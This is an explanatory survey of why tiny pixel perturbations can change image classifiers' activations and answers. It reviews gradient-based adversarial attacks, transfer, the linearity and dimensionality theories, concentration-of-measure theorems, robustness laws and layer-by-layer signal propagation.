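# Why small input changes can cause large changes in neural network activations, and how learned features differ from human perception

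## Inputs, activations and the two things to be explained

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, often many millions of them, until the network's answers fit a large set of labelled examples. Networks trained to name the object in a photograph are now very accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them name a different object. The patterns they rely on are also often different from the shapes and parts that a person would point to.

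### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, usually enter a network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files normally store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The list is a vector, written x. A CIFAR-10 image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a slightly altered copy is another point very close by.

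The network passes this vector through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The commonest choice keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so that a whole layer computes

h = max(0, Wx + b),

where W holds the weights and b the biases. (In a convolutional layer, common in image networks, each unit receives only a small patch of the image and the same weights serve every patch. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.) The nonlinear function matters: without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

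A unit's activation is the number it outputs. A layer's activations form a vector, written φ(x), which is the input to the next layer. The last layer outputs one score per class, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. A change to the picture can therefore change the answer only by changing the activations in between.

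### Small changes, random and chosen

A perturbation is a small vector δ added to an image x, giving x + δ. Two common measures of its size are the L∞ size, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 size, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A test allows perturbations up to a size limit, written ε. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range.

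*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench's tests use L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The L2 limit applies to the combined change across all values, not to each value separately as L∞ does. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by only about 2.3/255, but the same limit would allow a single value to move by half its range. Both measures are only convenient stand-ins for what a person can see, and changes within these limits are usually hard or impossible to notice.

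A perturbation's direction matters much more than its size. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a standard 18-layer network that classified 94.85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With random noise of up to 0.03 per value (8/255 is 0.031), the network still got the images it had classified correctly right 97.64% of the time. Adversarial perturbations, which are chosen to change the network's answer, reduced its accuracy to zero. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that another standard network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under adversarial perturbations within 8/255.

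Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the distance one must move in a random direction to change it. They proved that if the boundary between classes is nearly flat around the image, the random distance is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input values. That factor is roughly 55 for CIFAR-10 and roughly 390 for ImageNet. An image can therefore be so close to a boundary that a very small perturbation changes the answer, even though almost every random perturbation of the same size does not.

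Finding the harmful direction takes little work for anyone who has the network's weights. One computes the gradient of the loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) with respect to the pixels, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the error, and the one-step method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

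δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Kurakin and colleagues refined the single-step method by taking several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and clipping the total change to keep it within ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this refinement, which works better than the single step.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run several strong searches, some of them gradient-based, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound, since a better search might cause more errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a limit of 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.6% on clean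 images. Its robustness comes from adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with their correct labels. More than a decade of work has reduced the problem considerably but has not eliminated it.

### The findings of 2013

Much of this research goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They studied classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), AlexNet, which was then a leading ImageNet network, and a very large network trained without labels on images from YouTube. For a given image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l.

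The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network. In a random selection of the altered AlexNet pictures, each looked unchanged, but the network labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about seventeen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly. The paper also reports that these tiny input perturbations produce large changes in the output of the last layer. A digit classifier with no hidden layers also failed, at an average distortion of 0.062, so the effect does not require depth.

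Then they fed the altered images to networks other than the one they had used to make them. The success of a perturbation against a second network is called transfer. In the most telling test they split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and recorded these error rates on perturbed test images:

| Perturbation | Network it was made for | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
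|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that works (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same directions, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks had error rates of about 2% on the untouched test images. People often cite this result, correctly, as showing that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, but the transfer depended on the perturbations' size. The smallest ones barely transferred to a network trained on entirely different images, perhaps because they stop just past the first network's own decision boundary. Somewhat larger perturbations in the same directions caused that network to make errors in 43% of cases, so their effect cannot be purely an accident of one training run.

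Szegedy and colleagues also reported a result that has held up less well. Earlier researchers had tried to understand networks by collecting the images that most strongly activate a given unit, assuming that each unit stands for something. Szegedy's group did this for single units and then for random combinations of units. For the combinations, they picked a random direction v in the space of activations and collected the images for which the product of v and φ(x) was largest. These images looked as coherent as those for a single unit (digits with a similar loop or stroke, for instance). The group concluded that single high-level units are no more meaningful than random combinations, and that the information lies in the space as a whole.

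Their evidence was visual inspection of small sets of images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim quantitatively. They compared each of the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet with a large library of labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one unit. Then they rotated the activation space at random, which mixes all the units together without losing any information. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts, which showed that single units in that layer were special after all.

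Single units seem to have an advantage over random combinations because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which somewhat favours lining up meaningful properties with units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on newer networks and found that this advantage disappeared in layers with no nonlinear function. Well-chosen combinations, however, do better than single units on average, according to work summarised in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). The claim that units are no better than random mixtures was therefore wrong as a general rule, but the broader idea of looking at directions in the whole space has become standard practice. For example, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to interpret learned directions in six recent vision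 networks instead of single units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has two main meanings in this literature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a score for how furry the image is. The definition does not require any network to compute that function.

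For Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space. If the features present in an image have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and the network assigns them the directions W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activation vector is

φ(x) = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

The equation also connects the meanings of "feature". Each strength aᵢ is a number that depends on the image, usually in a complicated nonlinear way, so it is a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The network represents that number along the direction Wᵢ. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction the "feature vector" and the strength the "feature activation".

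The distinction matters in practice because a property of images can predict the label well without having a direction in a particular network. Two directions can also overlap, so that a change along one is partly a change along the other. This must happen when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A list of functions does not capture this overlap.

Researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions and the elements of learned dictionaries among the things now called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts some concept and causally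 affects the network's behaviour with respect to it. They add that the concept need not be one people have a word for.

### Sensitivity and content

There are two things to explain. The first is sensitivity, or why a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the activations and the answer. The second is content, or why networks use patterns that people do not.

Sensitivity to small input changes and features that differ from human perception could occur separately. For example, a classifier might label a picture "aeroplane" whenever its average blueness passes some threshold, which is not how people recognise aeroplanes. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 cannot move that average by more than 8/255, so the classifier would be very stable except on pictures near the threshold. A network could also be fragile despite having familiar features. Its late layers might measure ears, whiskers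 and fur, much as a person might list the marks of a cat, while its early layers amplify faint pixel changes so strongly that the right perturbation sets off the whisker measure on a picture of a truck.

Studies of real networks give some support to both halves of the argument. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks of varying robust accuracy. Even the most robust ones confidently classified a vastly wider range of images than people would, including images that look like noise, so stability had not given them human-like perception. For the other half, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, their term for patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

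Still, the answers may be connected. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed sensitivity to many tiny changes adding up in a weighted sum, which does not depend on what the features are. Ilyas and colleagues argued that what the features are explains much of the sensitivity, because training rewards the fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, emphasized the overlap between feature directions and noted that no explanation was yet widely accepted.

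## How many tiny pixel changes add up

### One unit

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for sensitivity starts from the weighted sum inside a single unit. Before the nonlinear function acts, a unit with n inputs has the total w·x + b. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes that total by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. Each term reaches this maximum when the pixel value rises by ε if its weight is positive and falls by ε if its weight is negative. The largest shift is therefore ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if the weights have an average absolute value of m. For a fixed m, this shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

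Suppose one unit receives a whole ImageNet picture, so n = 150,528. Its weights all have size 0.01, with mixed signs, and ε is 8/255. The best choice of signs for the pixel changes shifts the total by about 47. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.12. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, but their effects differ by a factor of √n ≈ 388. Even changing each pixel value by one step out of 255 can shift the total by almost 6.

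Whether 47 is a lot depends on the unit's total before the change. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the positive and negative terms in that total mostly cancel too. For a mid-grey picture, with all its values at 0.5, the total would typically be about 2, so a shift of 47 would be much larger than the total itself.

Early units in real convolutional networks take input from small patches, often with fewer than 200 values in the first layer, so tiny pixel changes don't add up to a large shift in any one of them. The argument applies to these networks only if the network as a whole behaves roughly like one long weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

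Their evidence was that the one-step method, which treats the network as linear, works well. They first tried it on logistic regression, a classifier with a single weighted sum, for which the method finds the exact worst case. With ε = 0.25, the classifier's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. That limit is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. At the same limit, a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on digits with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while training on perturbations from the one-step method reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise mostly cancels out in a weighted sum, so it gives training little to correct.

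### A linear classifier that is hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift matters only in relation to the total, which can also grow with the number of inputs. If all the weights in the example above are positive, the largest shift is still 47, but the mid-grey picture's total is about 750, so the perturbation changes it by only about 6%.

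They also constructed a classification task in which a linear classifier is not fragile. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine, which also classifies using a single weighted sum, on 5,000 images of each class. It separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. Moving an image to the boundary between the classes requires turning the whole right half grey, which changes each of its pixels by about 0.5, sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. A person would also call the result halfway between the classes. This classifier is perfectly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and many inputs are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

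In a second test, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly, both amount to a change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. The perturbations were plainly visible and looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

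Small pixel changes can add up to fool a classifier only if the sum of its absolute weights is large compared with the score that separates the classes. This happens when much of the weight falls on patterns that do little to separate them. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which the training images barely vary, until it lies close to the images, without any loss of accuracy. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits the tilt. The linear digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues fit this account. As the penalty increased, the average distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.14, although their test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

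### Larger images

In Goodfellow's formula, the shift is proportional to the number of inputs if the weights stay the same size, but Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights are smaller in units with more inputs. Before training, programmers give each unit random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, d, so that totals have the same spread in every layer. The typical weight therefore shrinks like 1/√d, and the largest shift grows like ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. With weights of that size, a unit that receives a whole ImageNet picture can shift by about 12 instead of 47, and one that receives a whole CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.7.

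They extended this from one unit to whole networks. For small ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries, so the gradient takes the place of the weights in the earlier formula. They proved that this sum grows like √d in both fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof applies to any images, but it assumes that the weights are independent between layers, with mean zero and the standard variance, and that the nonlinear function switches off half the units independently of the weights. These conditions hold at least approximately before training, but training breaks them. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

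Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether this growth persists after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side through pixel copying, then training similar networks at each size. Accuracy did not change, but the gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with them. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size, and enough of it removed the dependence at about the point where accuracy began to fall. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, as if the networks reverted to their untrained behaviour away from the training examples.

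Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also found that ordinarily trained networks became more fragile when MNIST digits were enlarged, but they attributed this to weak training rather than to dimension. They proved that if each pixel of an image is copied into a b × b block, the best possible classifier for the enlarged images tolerates exactly the same change per pixel as the best one for the originals. Adversarially trained networks closely matched this result. The paper also compares CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The two tasks have almost the same number of inputs (3,072 and 3,136) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

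Copying pixels adds no detail, so these experiments don't show what happens with real high-resolution pictures. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks. For each network, they measured the smallest mean squared pixel change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels, this threshold fell for the most robust network at each size, by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. Growth like √d would predict a factor of about 39, so the trend is in the expected direction but weaker. Adversarial training made networks harder to fool at each size but did not stop the decline.

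One of their designs resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so its number of inputs never changes. Without defences, it still became 6 to 26 times easier to fool by the same measure as the original pictures got larger. The size of the network's weights cannot explain that. A likelier reason is that a larger original gives an attacker more pixel values to change.

### Following the gradient in random networks

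Simon-Gabriel's result concerns the slope of the loss at a single image. A steep slope does not guarantee that a small change will produce a wrong answer, because the function might flatten out before the answer changes. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a small change does flip the answer in certain networks with random weights. These networks have a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, and a single output whose sign is the answer. For any given image x and almost every draw of the weights, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the answer, where d is the input dimension.

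The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. If the image is scaled to length √d, a typical pixel value is about 1. Random weights of the standard size keep the totals in every layer, and therefore the output, roughly that size too. The slope cannot be close to zero, because each layer has far more inputs than outputs and can still change its outputs in any direction after about three quarters of its inputs switch off. A short move through image space also switches few units on or off, so the slope stays above a fixed minimum along the whole path. An output of about 1 therefore reaches zero within a distance of about 1, while the image has length √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10.

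Daniely and Schacham also trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient steps produced an adversarial perturbation a few units long, roughly what the theorem for random networks would suggest.

Later work relaxed the requirement that layers shrink. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) reports that Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had proved the result for general two-layer networks, and extends it to any fixed number of layers whose widths are not too unequal. The result holds because the function that the whole network computes is very close to linear in a fairly large region around a typical input, even though the slope of each unit can jump abruptly. This proves Goodfellow's premise for random networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional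 Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the study to convolutional networks.

Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so none of this depends on the images. The theorem's weakness is that it assumes random weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) raises this objection and proves that, in some settings, training leads two-layer networks to fragile solutions even when robust ones that fit the same examples exist.

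### Almost everything is near the boundary

In another group of theorems, the cause lies in the data, and the results apply to every classifier, whatever its weights. These theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. Widening the northern half of an ordinary globe of radius 1 southwards by 0.05 makes it cover 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the same widening makes it cover more than 98%, because a random point typically lies only about 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 from the equator, whichever equator one picks. The isoperimetric inequality implies that any other region covering half of the sphere grows at least as fast when widened.

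Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a statement about classifiers in four steps:

1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. All the other labels together then fill at least half.
2. Widen the region of the other labels by ε. It now covers almost everything.
3. The only safe images of the chosen class are those outside the widened region, and their total volume is tiny.
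4. The chance that a random image of the class is safe is at most this volume times U, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere (U = 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole space).

For images with values between 0 and 1 and an L2 limit of ε, the share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to get wrong is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(This form is from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected an error in the published exponent.) If U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is over 99%, although the space of CIFAR-10 images is 55 units from corner to corner. This result applies even to a perfect classifier, but it depends heavily on how one measures the size of a change. For L∞ limits, such as the 8/255 in the worked example, it guarantees almost nothing, and Shafahi and colleagues showed that this is not just a weakness of their proof.

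Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), assumed instead that the classifier makes at least a few ordinary errors. Their data were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

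"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z depends only on the error rate. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Networks of very different designs came close to the limit, so their fragility on these data followed from their rare errors. This fragility was not inevitable, because a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data.

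In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used a more realistic model of images. They assumed that a generator produces every image from a list of normally distributed random numbers, and that a small change in the list makes only a small change in the image. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for any classifier, moving the list a distance of 2 can change the label of over 80% of images. A list of k numbers is typically about √k from the origin, so a distance of 2 is relatively small when k is large. The same reasoning shows that two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

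### How far real images fit the theorems

Real images satisfy these assumptions poorly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the images of a class fill a tiny part of the space, and U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class's images and expressed it as exp(−λn), where n is the number of inputs. Shafahi's theorem guarantees nothing unless π times the mean squared pixel change is larger than λ. For the seed photographs, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels per side and 2.91 at 96. The perturbations that fooled their networks had mean squared changes of about 0.0001 or less, which is thousands of times too small. The volumes are rough estimates, because the method needs more images than inputs and the team had to create most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. But an error of a few tens of per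 cent would not close this gap.

So the theorem does not apply to the pictures on which fooling became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it an open question whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They also proved a new theorem of the same kind, again for bounded U, showing that in high dimensions, forcing a particular wrong label takes hardly any more distortion than forcing any wrong label. Consistent with this, the extra distortion in their experiments shrank as images grew.

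The other two theorems leave a similar gap. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues described a set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies 6.59 from a random digit on average. A standard convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so geometry permits a far more robust classifier than training had produced. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. In practice, perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to fool standard networks on a quarter of images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network. These networks were therefore 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires.

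The best possible classifier becomes harder to fool as the number of pixels per underlying factor rises, so high dimension can even help when images depend on few factors. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fitted simple statistical models with different numbers of factors to 784-pixel images of the digits 0 and 6, then worked out the best possible classifier for each model. In the examples shown, fooling the classifier took an L2 change of 22.6 with one factor, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred.

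### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent one that also fits its training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result of this kind about the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Fitting n examples exactly takes roughly n parameters (adjustable numbers), but keeping the Lipschitz constant small as well takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. With p parameters, the constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p).

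The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need about 150 million parameters, while any fit at all needs about 50,000. These figures are only an indication, because the law assumes that the inputs show the kind of concentration described above, or are a mixture of groups that do. It also assumes that the labels are noisy, that the function fits them more closely than the noise warrants, and that the weights are not extremely large. Having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit, but the law does not guarantee that training will find one.

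Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about concentration and proved a lower limit of order √(n/p), without the factor d, for arbitrary data in a bounded region. They also showed that if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, then in the worst case no function of any size can fit them all smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke's law concerned squared error, but image classifiers usually train on other losses. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have since extended laws of this type to a broad family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

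### People also receive high-dimensional input

The human retina has more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells, far more than any network discussed here has inputs, so if the number of inputs were enough to cause fragility, people should be very easy to fool. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence against the idea that no robust classifier exists, since people seem to be robust and rarely wrong. Daniely and Schacham similarly defended their approach by arguing that adversarial perturbations are puzzling only because people can do the task without suffering from them, so a good explanation has to work even where a robust classifier exists. Their explanation does, because it attributes the perturbations to the network's weights, whereas a theorem about every classifier would also apply to the human visual system.

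Fawzi and colleagues concluded that either small changes exist that would fool people, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many independent factors. Nobody can yet rule out the first possibility, because a worst-case search needs gradients, which no one can compute for a brain. The measurements on real images favour the second, since each class fills so little of the space.

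## How a change grows or fades from layer to layer

A single weighted sum is enough to add up many tiny pixel changes. But a network that labels photographs has dozens of layers, and each one can stretch, shrink or rotate the change it receives. The combined effect of these steps determines how far apart the activations for two nearly identical pictures end up.

### A product of matrices

Suppose the input to the layer h = max(0, Wx + b) changes by a small amount δ. The units' totals then change by Wδ. A unit with a positive total passes its part of the change on. A unit with a negative total outputs zero both before and after, so its part disappears. As long as no total crosses zero, the layer's output changes by exactly DWδ, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. DW is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates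 each output to each input. After L layers, the change is

δ_L = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁ δ = Jδ.

The Jacobian of the whole network, J, is the product of the layers' Jacobians. It differs from image to image because the image determines which units are on. For smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, D contains the slopes of the curve instead of ones and zeros. The formula is then a close approximation for small δ.

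The gain of a change is its output length divided by its input length, both Euclidean, and it depends on the change's direction. J maps the sphere of all changes of length 1 onto an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of its axes are the singular values of J. The largest singular value is the largest gain that any tiny change can have at that image. A CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and only ten class scores, so at most ten singular values are nonzero. A random change has only about √(10/3,072), or 6%, of its length along the ten input directions that affect the scores, while an attacker can put the whole change along the most sensitive direction.

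Because the matrices multiply, modest gains compound. A change that grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of 20 layers ends up about 3,300 times as large. If each layer instead multiplies the change by 0.9, about 12% of it is left after 20 layers.

Multiplying the largest possible gains of all the layers gives an upper limit on the gain of the whole network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this by showing that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants. But the limit is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and is followed by a 90° rotation and then an identical layer, the product of the maxima is 9. But the rotation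 swaps the coordinates, so the second layer halves what the first tripled and triples what the first halved, and every change grows by a factor of exactly 1.5. For twenty such layers with a 90° rotation between neighbours, the product of the maxima is about 3.5 billion, while the true gain is about 58.

### Order and chaos in random networks

Whether changes typically grow or fade is easiest to work out for networks with random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected networks with random weights scaled in the usual way, to a variance of σ_w²/N for a layer with N inputs. In very wide layers, the squared gain of a random change settles at a predictable average:

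χ₁ = σ_w² × (average squared slope of the nonlinear function).

The ReLU function, max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. Programmers commonly initialize ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2, which makes χ₁ = 1.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, and the activations for any two inputs become more similar with depth until they are almost the same. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs drift apart. The separation levels off because tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1, and the correlation between the two activation vectors falls to a fixed level, which is close to zero for very large weights. In the tanh networks that Poole and colleagues simulated, with 1,000 units per layer, the length of the activation vector settled within about 4 layers,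 but the correlation took about 20. A network with fewer than about 20 layers ends before the correlation settles, hence the term "transient chaos".

χ₁ also determines whether a network can learn. During training, gradients pass backwards through the same weight matrices, so in layers of equal width their squared size also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. In the ordered phase they vanish before they reach the early layers, and in the chaotic phase they explode. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers a signal survives. In the ordered phase, the correlation between two inputs approaches 1 exponentially, over a characteristic depth of −1/log χ₁ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99. They trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked only when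 the depth was not much greater than this characteristic depth. A very deep plain network that strongly damped every change from the start would therefore be stable but impossible to train.

Deep networks usually start training near the border between order and chaos, where a random change neither grows nor fades on average. A deliberately chosen change can still grow. In a wide ReLU layer with σ_w² = 2, a random change has an average squared gain of 1, but the largest possible gain is about 1 + √2, or 2.4.

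In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) moved the input along a curve, such as a circular arc between two MNIST digits, and measured the length of the path that the activations trace in each layer. They proved that if the initial weights are large enough, the expected length grows at least exponentially with depth. Making the layers wider changes only the rate. An untrained convolutional network for CIFAR-10 showed similar growth, except that the path became shorter at pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations. In a trained CIFAR-10 network, adding noise to the weights of an early layer reduced accuracy more than adding it to a late one, as expected if changes compound, since an early disturbance passes through more layers.

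According to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), researchers have extended this analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. All of these results assume very wide layers and independent random weights, so they describe the start of training.

### Switching, normalisation and skip connections

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it can remove part of a difference between two inputs but never enlarge it. Any growth must come from the weights or from rescaling. When a change is large enough to switch some units on or off, the matrix D changes, and so does the gain of everything that follows. Raghu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions, with a different linear function on each. The output is continuous across the borders between these regions and only its slope jumps, so a single unit switching on or off cannot by itself produce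 a sudden change of answer.

Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation divides each unit's value by its typical spread on the training images and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the layer multiplies any difference in that unit by a constant, which can be large if the unit normally varies little. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, divides by the spread of the current activation vector instead. This removes a change that makes every activation 10% larger, and the effect of any other change depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to.

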